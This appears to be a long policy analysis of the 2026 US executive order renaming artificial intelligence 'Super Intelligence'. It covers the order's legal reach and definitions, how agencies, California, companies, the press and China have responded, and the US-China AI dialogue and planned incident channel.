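The best evidence that Xi was merely being polite is Trump's remark that Xi "seemed to like" the name. A guest could smile, nod or call a new word interesting out of courtesy to an enthusiastic host. Xi also had reasons to keep Trump in a good mood. Yew (2026), in *In Washington, Xi got the word he wanted*, argues that Xi got "respect" into the formula for the relationship, a key Chinese goal. Lowy Institute's *Trump rolled out the red carpet* (2026) interprets China's deference to history and protocol during the visit as part of a calculated bid to control the story. On that view, a kind word about "super intelligence" would have been a small favour to a host who was giving Xi something he valued more.

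Adoption is the least likely of the three, mainly because of the ministry's answer. Acceptance and politeness are harder to tell apart, and both can be true. Xi may have made a pleasant remark on Thursday that his foreign ministry turned into a position on Saturday. If he said something like "call it what you like", Trump's "seemed to like" and the ministry's "respects" would both be fair descriptions, and only the White House's "agreed" would overstate what he said.

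## What US orders and laws say about the name

Even if Xi had explicitly promised Trump that he would say "super intelligence", the promise would almost certainly have no legal force. States make binding agreements when they intend to be bound, and they normally put the terms in writing. An American president can make a binding agreement through a treaty, which needs the Senate's consent, or through an executive agreement, which doesn't and is far more common. Neither government's account of the visit mentions a signed text about the name.

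In principle, a president's spoken promise could bind a country without a signature. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation 14 years earlier. The minister was answering a formal request about a territorial claim, and he wrote down what he had said. Nobody has published Xi's words about the name, however, and the promise as reported is too vague for a court to apply.

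The fact sheet can't fill these gaps. A state can sometimes bind itself by a public declaration. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 that France was bound by its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although it had signed nothing. By the same principle, a White House document could at most bind the United States, and only if the government clearly meant to take on a legal obligation. It can't bind China, whose officials did not write it. China also didn't accept the claim by staying silent, since its foreign ministry replied within hours and described the wording as American.

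The fact sheet doesn't bind American agencies either. To change what they write, Trump had to give them an instruction.

### What the naming order requires

Trump gave that instruction on 29 September in Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) explains that such orders are numbered, cite the president's authority and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An executive order is a president's directive to officials of the executive branch, so this one applies to federal departments and agencies. Congress, the courts, the states, private companies and China remain free to choose their own words.

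Some technology executives also signed a document that day. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump posted two pages signed by him and six industry leaders, including Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the companies' document as a separate accord. The executives' signatures do not add to the order's legal force, which rests on Trump's authority alone.

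The order's stated purpose is to update the government's vocabulary. webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a report by ANI, reports the order's argument that frontier systems, the most capable ones, now go well beyond copying or automating particular parts of human thinking. The order adds that they amplify human ingenuity and that official terms should reflect this. The old name dates from about 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, as Stanciuc recounts. The order's argument is better than Trump's complaint that "artificial" sounds fake, because it at least concerns what the machines can do. But it covers only frontier systems, and the order renames all the others too.

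According to Stanciuc, the only consultation the order cites is a Truth Social poll in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Followers had preferred "superior" in at least one earlier poll, so this one gave Trump popular support for the word he had chosen. Stanciuc places the poll after the UN speech, by which time Trump was already using "super". The order apparently doesn't give Xi's agreement as a reason, though the White House had announced it four days earlier. Trump didn't need a foreign leader's consent to instruct his own agencies, so the omission is weak evidence about what Xi said.

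Under the central clause, the executive branch "shall use" the new terms and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old ones "in any applicable setting". Compton calls "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term, which is milder than a ban on acknowledging the old ones. Taken literally, the ban would require officials to ignore a letter about AI, which they often could not lawfully do. Under the Freedom of Information Act, for example, an agency must process a request that reasonably describes the records, whatever the requester calls the technology. Ignoring the old name would also defeat the purpose of the incident channel, since Chinese officials will presumably keep writing *rengong zhineng*.

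The order avoids such conflicts by applying only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", so it gives way whenever a statute requires something else. Stanciuc takes the phrase as an admission that the order may not reach very far. That may be reading too much into it, since presidents put similar words into many orders.

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, lists the documents that must change: official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. The order doesn't cover statutes because a president can't amend them.

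The order is also not retroactive, so agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts, grants, technical documents or earlier presidential actions. Trump's own earlier orders therefore keep the old name, including *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, June 2026). An agency reporting on its work under that order should now write "SI", although the order's title still uses "Artificial Intelligence".

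### Why a spam filter counts as Super Intelligence

Trump's order gives Super Intelligence the meaning that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) gives to artificial intelligence. Congress enacted that provision on 1 January 2021 as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the same definition for "artificial intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025), so the two orders use different names for the same systems.

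The statutory definition describes a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. It also describes how such systems work, from taking in information to choosing what to do.

An ordinary email spam filter is a good test of how much this covers. Many filters learn from word counts, a technique more than 20 years old. Suppose half of all messages are junk, and the word "prize" appears in 20% of the junk but only 1% of the wanted mail. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 junk ones and 5 wanted ones will contain the word, so a new message with "prize" in it has a 100 in 105 chance of being junk, or about 95%. The filter combines many such clues and blocks the message if the result is above a set limit.

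| Part of the statutory definition | How the filter meets it |
|---|---|
| A machine-based system | It is software on a mail server |
| Objectives set by people | Keep junk out of the inbox and let wanted mail in |
| Predictions, recommendations or decisions | It estimates how likely a message is to be junk and decides where to put it |
| Influence on a real or virtual environment | It changes what the user sees in the inbox |
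| Machine and human inputs, used to perceive an environment | It reads incoming messages and records which ones users report as spam |
| Automated analysis that turns these perceptions into a model | It counts how often each word occurs in junk and in wanted mail |
| Use of the model to formulate options for information or action | It applies the counts to a new message, which it can deliver, flag or block |

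The filter meets every part of the definition, so under the order it is Super Intelligence. A simpler filter that only checks the sender against a list someone typed in is a harder case, because it makes decisions but builds no model from what it perceives. It qualifies only if the second sentence of the definition describes typical systems rather than adding requirements.

Neither sentence sets a minimum level of ability or compares the machine with a person, so the legal label is much broader than the researchers' idea of superintelligence. Trump justified the name by what the best AI systems can do, but he applied it to nearly all of them. This breadth also fits poorly with the order's purpose clause, because the label covers even a word-counting filter, which does little to "unlock new forms of creativity".

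Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who advises on privacy and AI, writes in *AI by any other name?* that the label currently covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI. She calls the immediate change linguistic. Even so, the government's label is easy to confuse with the idea of superintelligence. The summary at the top of her article, published by the privacy association IAPP, spells the label as one word, "superintelligence", although the order and the article itself use two.

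The definition also came too late to be part of anything Xi agreed to. The White House used "SI" in the fact sheet on 25 September, and Trump gave the term its legal meaning on 29 September. The fact sheet's mention of "SI incidents" is consistent with that meaning, but Xi had been given only a name, and Trump had not yet told his own officials what it covered.

### The proposal to Congress

The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence. Kratsios was also to consider changes to the statutory definition of AI and recommend any further executive action.

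It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. Accounts of the order also differ on who was to receive the proposal. webindia123 says he was to submit it to Congress, and Stanciuc likewise describes a definition drafted for Congress. Wiley mentions recommendations to the president but does not specify who receives the legislative text. If it went to the president first, there could be a finished draft that no one outside the government has seen. If Kratsios missed the deadline, outsiders could do little, because executive orders normally state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court.

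Kratsios had to choose how to define "Super Intelligence." The simplest proposal would replace "artificial" with "super" and leave the rest of the provision unchanged, so the definition would still cover spam filters. A definition that matched the order's stated purpose would cover only highly capable systems. The government would then need another name for the systems it excluded, and the obvious candidate is "artificial intelligence," the term Trump has told agencies not to acknowledge. Congress could also define both terms, with Super Intelligence as a special class of AI. That would be closer to how researchers use the words, but it would undo the replacement Trump ordered.

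Wiley expects the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He stressed the technology's benefits for growth and science, opposed new international bodies that might constrain it, and described American work on testing models and on cybersecurity. The speech offers few clues to how he would word a definition. Wiley also lists laws that might need amending: the 2020 act itself, the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research, and the provisions that authorise AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

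In laws like these, a definition helps determine what an agency may spend money on or set standards for. Changing only the name would not affect this, but if Congress narrowed the definition, some programmes could shrink without a vote to cut them. So the proposal could matter more than the order, but only if it does more than change the name.

Any proposal would still need a member of Congress to introduce it and majorities in both houses. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, five weeks after the deadline, and bills not passed by then lapse. Trump may have had such legislation in mind when he reportedly said the name would be mandatory, but a statutory definition only sets what a word means within a law and doesn't require anyone to say it.

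### California's counter-order

California responded within a day. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat and frequent critic of Trump, signed Executive Order N-10-26, which keeps the name "artificial intelligence" in state agencies. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced the order under the line "Signs executive order declaring the obvious". Newsom added that super intelligence "is clearly not coming from the White House".

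Newsom's joke is a real legal order, but it changes little. Trump's order never applied to state agencies, so they did not need protection from it, and they were already using the old name. Twelve days earlier, Newsom had used "AI" and "artificial intelligence" throughout the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which criticised Congress for inaction. His office describes the new order as permanent, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and a later governor can revoke it as easily as a later president can revoke Trump's.

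In practice, this discourages state agencies from copying federal wording, for example when they adapt federal guidance or apply for grants. The closest the administration has come to responding is Trump's "enemy" post of 8 October, which would cover Newsom among many others.

### What happens to existing AI laws

California's laws matter more than its counter-order because companies must obey them. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 and took effect in 2026, sets safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models and regulates those models under the name "artificial intelligence". On the day of the counter-order, he signed more bills that use the same term. One stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker, and another bars lawyers from handing core legal work to it, the Governor of California announced. These duties depend on what a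 system is and does, so a company can't escape them by calling its product SI.

Federal statutes keep their terms too. Dickey warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all. For example, California's statutes define AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The word-counting spam filter does that, so it meets both the California and federal definitions. The filter with the typed-in list infers nothing, so it is probably outside California's definition, but it might still be Super Intelligence if meeting the first sentence of the federal definition is enough. The definitions already differed before the name changed, but people who assume that SI is simply the federal word for AI could overlook the difference.

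Wiley sees a similar risk for companies whose compliance programmes follow international standards and industry practice, which still use the term AI. For now, the parties to a contract can address this with one line stating that both names have the meaning in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). That line would also protect them if Congress later gave Super Intelligence a narrower meaning. Without it, they could end up arguing over whether an "SI" clause from October 2026 covered all AI or only the most powerful kind.

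## Which name governments and companies have used since

If Xi had adopted the name for China, Chinese ministries should by now be using it in their own documents. American usage is much weaker evidence of what he agreed to, because Trump had announced the change before the two men met. It does show how much work a government has to do to get a leader's new term into its documents.

American diplomats were among the first told to use the new name. On 22 September, the day of Trump's UN speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed the bureau in charge of US missions to the UN and other international bodies. He told staff to change the name in "our documents and positions" and to say "SI" in all remarks, according to Lee (2026), in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. It was unclear at the time whether other bureaus would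 follow. Drager sent the email two days before Trump's main talks with Xi and a week before the naming order. Part of the State Department was therefore already using the name when Xi supposedly agreed to it, so the Americans probably wanted his approval of a decision they had already made.

Four weeks later, an internal cable had extended the change to the whole department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The cable exempts legal language and historical records, much as the naming order does.

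### Federal agencies

The Department of Energy used different terms before and after the order in its announcements about the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. On 22 July the department published *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026), whose full title includes "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery". On 8 October, with the programme's purpose unchanged, it announced another $159 million for 12 projects in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). A second release that morning, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship* (Department of Energy, 2026), describes the aim as a "Super Intelligence (SI)-ready scientific workforce".

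The Justice Department has gone further by using the name in law enforcement. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". Its officials spoke of "SI misconduct", "SI-enabled threats" and the "SI ecosystem", and the announcement doesn't use the old name.

The Pentagon announced on 13 November that it had renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, called the new name "a clear signal" of the Pentagon's direction but said that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

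*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports one practical change on the redesigned website: the leadership page now lists only Stanley and his deputy, whereas earlier versions also named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and control. The new name may not have caused the shorter list, since an office can remove names at any time, but the rebranding gave it an occasion to rebuild the site.

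Some of the new bodies have names so similar that reporters confuse them. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". In November the Justice Department formed its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force as the department's main link to the White House group. Newsweek's review of the renaming, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), attributes the December guidance to a task force led by Clayton, but it came from the Justice Department's group, which is co-chaired by Stephen Weiss, a senior department official.

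Giella's review, published on 6 December, is the broadest survey of federal usage so far. She judges officials "mostly compliant" but found both names on the websites of leading agencies. For example, on its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but later uses "AI" four times. She also notes that half of the Energy Department's 12 new projects have "AI" in their titles.

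The four remaining uses of "AI" on the State Department's web page look like an unfinished edit, since the department controls the page and both the naming order and the October cable cover websites. The Energy Department, by contrast, seems to have kept the project titles and used the new name in everything it wrote around them. Research teams normally choose their own project titles, and the naming order doesn't require agencies to rewrite existing grants. For example, a project on RNA led by the University of California San Diego has "AI Advantage" in its title, and the description below it mentions "training SI models". This is confusing to read, but it may be exactly what the order requires.

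The White House was also slow to follow its own rule. On 8 October, nine days after signing the order, Trump called people who use the old name "THE ENEMY". His staff were still using it at the time, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which cites Axios. By December the White House was promoting several programmes under the new name, including a competition for children, Giella reports.

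American agencies had a signed order, more than two months to follow it, and a president who cared intensely about the word, but they still used both names. A Chinese official who believed that Xi had agreed to the name could easily have taken as long to adopt it. So the Chinese documents of 26 September can't show on their own whether Xi agreed. Later documents are better evidence if they concern China's own policy.

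### Congress, companies and the press

Members of Congress don't have to follow the order, and some have said they won't. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote on 1 December that from next year Congress "will not call artificial intelligence by the term SI". He made an exception for the most advanced language models, if they are close to superintelligence or have reached it. Democrats take control of the legislature in January after winning the midterm elections, so his prediction is plausible, but he can't guarantee which term other members will use.

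Lieu's exception would reserve "SI" for a small class of very capable systems, which is nearly the opposite of the order's definition. The difference matters when politicians propose regulation. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Giella. Sanders evidently means a future technology, but a reader using the order's definition would think the ban also covered existing software such as spam filters.

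Companies are harder to assess because many of them used "superintelligence" before Trump did. Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. When its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned this autumn about losing control of "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter" than people, he meant a machine that doesn't exist yet. Counting such statements as support for Trump's label would greatly exaggerate its success. A better test is whether a company calls the products it already sells "SI".

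By that test, there is little sign of a general change. Six industry leaders signed Trump's accord at the White House on 29 September, and Salon reported soon afterwards that prominent people in the industry were embracing the name. But signing was a public gesture and doesn't commit a company to rewriting its manuals. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, welcomed the term in an interview with Giella because it "acknowledges the direction" of the technology. He defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field, so he was praising the name as a forecast. Military Times reported a similar view among some experts, who considered the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

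The Justice Department's guidance may do more than the accord to spread the name, because companies' lawyers now have to know what prosecutors mean by "SI", even though companies don't have to use the term. The accord began partly as a ceremony for the new name. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department's nine-page memo also cites the accord when it tells companies to have internal controls that detect and fix problems quickly.

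Two specialist publications explained the term differently. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) put "SI" in its headline and described it as the department's term for "advanced AI". Smalley wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout and, when quoting the memo, added the old name in brackets after "SI". Her version is closer to the naming order, whose definition sets no minimum for how advanced a system must be. If prosecutors use that definition, a compliance officer who relied on Compliance Week's explanation could wrongly conclude that the guidance doesn't apply to a company's simpler software.

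General news outlets have mostly kept "AI" and used the new name only when quoting it or naming the office. The Associated Press' story about Clayton's appointment ran under two headlines. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) calls the new body "a new federal AI task force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) gives the official name in quotation marks and then adds "on AI", presumably because readers would not otherwise know what the body was for. Vincent likewise writes "AI" in her own sentences and "Super Intelligence Office" for the office. These examples don't prove that any of the outlets has a formal rule. Trump's complaint in late November about Fox News and The Wall Street Journal suggests that even friendly newsrooms had kept "AI".

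Newsweek calls the change a "superintelligence rebrand" in its headline. The one-word spelling blurs the distinction between the label and the researchers' idea, much as the summary of Dickey's article does.

### China and other countries

Chinese journalists have used the new name when reporting American news. Early on 4 December, Beijing time, the financial newswire Cailian Press (2026) published a short item on the Justice Department's guidance. It translated the task force's name using *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence") and said the guidance applied to companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence technology". It didn't put the term in quotation marks or explain that the Americans meant AI.

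Cailian Press doesn't speak for the Chinese government. Its item appeared only 21 minutes after the American announcement, so someone probably translated the announcement quickly and literally. The item is still consistent with the foreign ministry's answer of 26 September that China respects the American formulation. A Chinese writer can call an American task force by its American name without changing what China calls its own technology, just as an American newspaper can write about the Chinese Communist Party's "united front" without adopting the idea.

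The name is also more ambiguous in Chinese than in English. *Chaoji zhineng* is already a common translation of the researchers' term "superintelligence" and the Chinese title of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. English writers can separate the two meanings with a space and capital letters, which Chinese does not use. The Cailian Press item could easily lead readers to think that American prosecutors were preparing for machines far more intelligent than people. Chinese officials would therefore have a practical reason to keep *rengong zhineng* for existing systems, whatever they thought of Trump.

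Adopting the name would also be a large and visible undertaking for the Chinese government, which would have many texts to rewrite. The State Council's 2017 national AI plan uses *rengong zhineng*, as do its 2025 "AI Plus" plan for spreading the technology through the economy and the amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026. These older texts are not evidence about what Xi said in September, since even the US government didn't change its old laws.

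Trump would probably have drawn attention to such a change. When he defended the name again on 4 December, he told reporters that "people are calling it that" but didn't name a foreign government in the remarks Giella quotes. That omission is only weak evidence that no such change occurred.

Other governments and international bodies also use the old name in their laws and institutions. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 2024, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Washington's change of vocabulary does not require the EU or the UN to rename either one. Jointly negotiated documents are a better indication of whether other governments are adopting the new name. Drager told American diplomats to use "SI" in their positions as well as their speeches, so other delegations will have to accept it, reject it or find a compromise whenever a joint text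 mentions the technology.

The table puts the main documents in order. It starts in July to show usage before Trump's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Document | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | US Department of Energy | First Genesis Mission projects | AI |
| 22 September | US State Department | Email to diplomats at international bodies | Orders a change from AI to SI |
| 26 September | China's foreign ministry | Eight-point list and answer to a reporter | AI; calls the other name American |
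| 4 October | ABC News, carrying the Associated Press | Report on Clayton's appointment | AI in the headline |
| 8 October | US Department of Energy | New Genesis Mission awards | SI, with AI in half of the 12 project titles |
| 20 October (date of report) | US State Department | Cable to all staff | Orders SI in official communications |
| 13 November | Pentagon | Renaming of its AI office | SI |
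| 3 December | US Department of Justice | Guidance for companies | SI |
| 4 December | Compliance Week | Report on the guidance | SI in the headline, explained as advanced AI |
| 4 December | Cailian Press, China | Report on the guidance | SI, for an American policy |
| 6 December (date of review) | US State Department | Pax Silica page | Both |

Most of these documents are in the table because the name made news or because an agency used it to announce something new. The table therefore over-represents prominent uses of "SI" and omits routine letters and technical manuals, where "AI" probably persists longest. It shows that several large agencies have adopted the new name and that both names are still in use, but it can't give a rate of compliance. The evidence is weakest for China because the only Chinese item from after September is a news report about the United States. The table therefore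 can't rule out that a Chinese ministry has used the new name for a policy of its own.

### The Gulf of America and the Department of War

Giella compares the confusion over SI to two earlier name changes Trump made by executive order. In January 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". In September 2025, he gave the Department of Defense the additional title "Department of War".

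Federal agencies quickly adopted the name "Gulf of America", and Florida changed the name in its state laws. Google Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, objected that Trump's order could apply only to the American part of the seabed, and her government sued Google. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 206 for a bill to write the new name into federal law, which also requires Senate approval.

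The Associated Press kept "Gulf of Mexico" while mentioning Trump's new name. Its editors reasoned that Trump's order had authority only within the United States and that the agency writes for readers around the world. The White House responded by barring the agency's reporters from some events. A federal judge ruled in April 2025 that officials could not exclude the agency because of the words it used, but two months later an appeals court suspended most of that ruling while the government appealed. The case was about access to the president, since the agency was already free to choose its own name for the gulf.

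The president has more control over the Department of War, but he could not formally rename it by himself. Congress had set the old name by law, so his order made the new one a secondary title. The department changed its signs and web address, and its officials use the new name. Vincent noted in late November 2026, more than a year after the order, that a formal change still requires an act of Congress. Her publication still writes "DOD", but some companies that deal with the department have used the new name. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote "Department of War" in public statements about their contracts in February 2026, although Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the department at the time.

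In both cases the new name caught on most among people who worked for Trump or needed something from his government, and least abroad. Super Intelligence has followed a similar pattern so far, with federal agencies using it most and California and most newsrooms using it least. It is also easily mistaken for superintelligence. The other two names did not have this problem, since people who disagree about what to call the gulf still know which body of water is meant.

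The gulf is also an example of how two governments can live with a disagreement about a name. American and Mexican officials each use their own name for it, and Google's map includes both. The American and Chinese accounts of the September summit similarly use different names for AI.

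## What the two governments agreed to do about AI

The United States and China have agreed to open an emergency line for AI, but each describes it in its own terms. Differences in wording could cause confusion in an emergency, when an official who receives a message has to know at once what the sender means.

Both governments confirm three commitments: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another round of talks in November 2026, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House wrote that "the two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as Stan reports. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Each government put its own country first and used its own term for the technology. The White House also described the dialogue as already established, while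 the ministry wrote that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

The Chinese list places the next exchange "in November 2026". Stan gives the American date as "by November 2026". The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) also says the next session was due "by November", so the word "by" probably comes from the White House rather than from one reporter. "By November" allows an October meeting, and read strictly even requires one, while the Chinese wording rules it out. But most people would accept a mid-November meeting under either wording.

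On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, used a third name for the dialogue when he said that China was ready to keep talking through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), which carries a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, adds that Guo wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Kratsios had just said that the talks must not drift toward global governance, so the two governments disagree about where the talks should lead.

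### How the talks came about

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarises China's account of the meeting as "very limited consensus" with no material outcome. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration. It identifies only one concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point, which Xi and President Joe Biden reached in Lima later in 2024. They affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

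The present talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Four days after he left, Guo announced that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date for the dialogue. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted soon afterwards that the United States had issued no similar statement. Trump's remarks on the flight home suggested that he and Xi had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards.

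Bessent had been more specific, saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him and treats his remark and Guo's announcement as describing the same initiative. But Bessent was worried about terrorists and criminals getting powerful models, while Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

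In May, China announced that the two presidents had agreed to the dialogue. The White House did not confirm this at first, but it announced the same dialogue in September. China likewise did not at first confirm the White House's claim about the name "super intelligence", but that silence doesn't show that the claim is false.

The talks took most of the summer to begin. On 7 September, when a possible AI dialogue came up, the Chinese side said that the two countries were keeping in touch about AI, according to China.com.cn's *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (2026). On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but covers it in only one sentence, at the end.

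On 24 September, the day of the main Trump-Xi talks, China's commerce ministry described the New York exchange as the countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This is why both governments referred to the "next" exchange when they announced the dialogue two days later. Anadolu nonetheless described the November talks as the first, a description that could also apply to the Geneva talks.

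How people count the meetings affects who is in charge. Diplomats and national security officials ran the Geneva meeting. Trade teams led by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier took over in New York. Guo, who speaks for the foreign ministry, calls the talks the "intergovernmental dialogue", the name China used for Geneva, so two Chinese ministries may have a claim to the dialogue. Trade negotiators are used to striking bargains, but they would need help from security and technical staff to deal with a model that was attacking computer networks.

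By October the two governments were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI a "potential deliverable" of the Shenzhen meeting, meaning a result the leaders could announce. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) attributes this to unnamed sources and describes both sides as competing to set the agenda. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered suggestions from outside experts at a Brookings Institution discussion in Washington.

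Bessent then addressed a New York dinner for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on United States-China Relations, where the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. Bessent said American officials would make "super intelligence" a focus of their consultations with China during the APEC meetings in Shenzhen. He hoped the two countries would build a channel for notifying each other of risks and would exchange standards for testing large models. His remarks are reported in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. The report dates the dinner to 11 November but went online at 4:01 that morning, New York time, so he probably spoke the evening before.

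Exchanging testing standards would be a modest but practical step. Developers test whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. If both countries tested for such abilities in similar ways, each could better understand the other's warnings about a dangerous model. They could compare methods without sharing the models, although detailed tests can reveal what a government is worried about.

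Bessent was still saying he hoped to build a notification channel more than six weeks after both governments had announced an agreement to set one up. Unless he meant a separate arrangement, the incident channel was probably not yet working.

### What happened in Shenzhen

*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported on 18 November that Xi had raised AI before he met Trump. At their meeting the next day, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump listed AI with things the countries could trade, calling for more cooperation "in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence". Both statements come from Xinhua's English account.

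Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI rules at the APEC leaders' meeting that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition does not rule out an arrangement between two governments, which is all that the dialogue and the channel require, but it makes a larger UN agreement of the sort Guo had in mind unlikely for now.

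Xinhua's account does not mention a round of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. It reports only one joint result, a decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It is unclear whether the November round took place, who led it if it did, and whether the channel now works. Officials could have held the round on the sidelines in Shenzhen, as Bessent's speech suggested, or later in the month. An account of a one-hour meeting between presidents would not necessarily mention the round.

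Trade talks had produced a more visible result. On 19 November, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip export controls. He thought both sides might want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy.

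In its English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua has Trump saying "super intelligence" and Xi saying "artificial intelligence". Its English report on the Washington summit in September had used "AI" for both men, so the agency had changed how it reported Trump's words but not Xi's.

This account is better evidence than the Chinese documents of 26 September, which officials may have written in a hurry. By 19 November, officials had had eight weeks to get used to the new term. Xinhua's writers knew it, since they used it when reporting Trump's remarks, so a delay in adopting it can't easily explain why they didn't use it for Xi's. The account is an edited summary, and Xi may have used a different word in the room. But if he had adopted the name for China, a state news agency would have had little reason to change his words. The account fits the foreign ministry's position that "super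 intelligence" is the American term, which China respects.

### How an incident channel would work

The two governments have agreed to set up a channel, but the published texts don't name an office to run it, list what a message should contain, or oblige either government to use it. Stan reports that before the summit, American officials suggested an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. According to The Express Tribune, Bessent has also raised the possibility of protocols for autonomous agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

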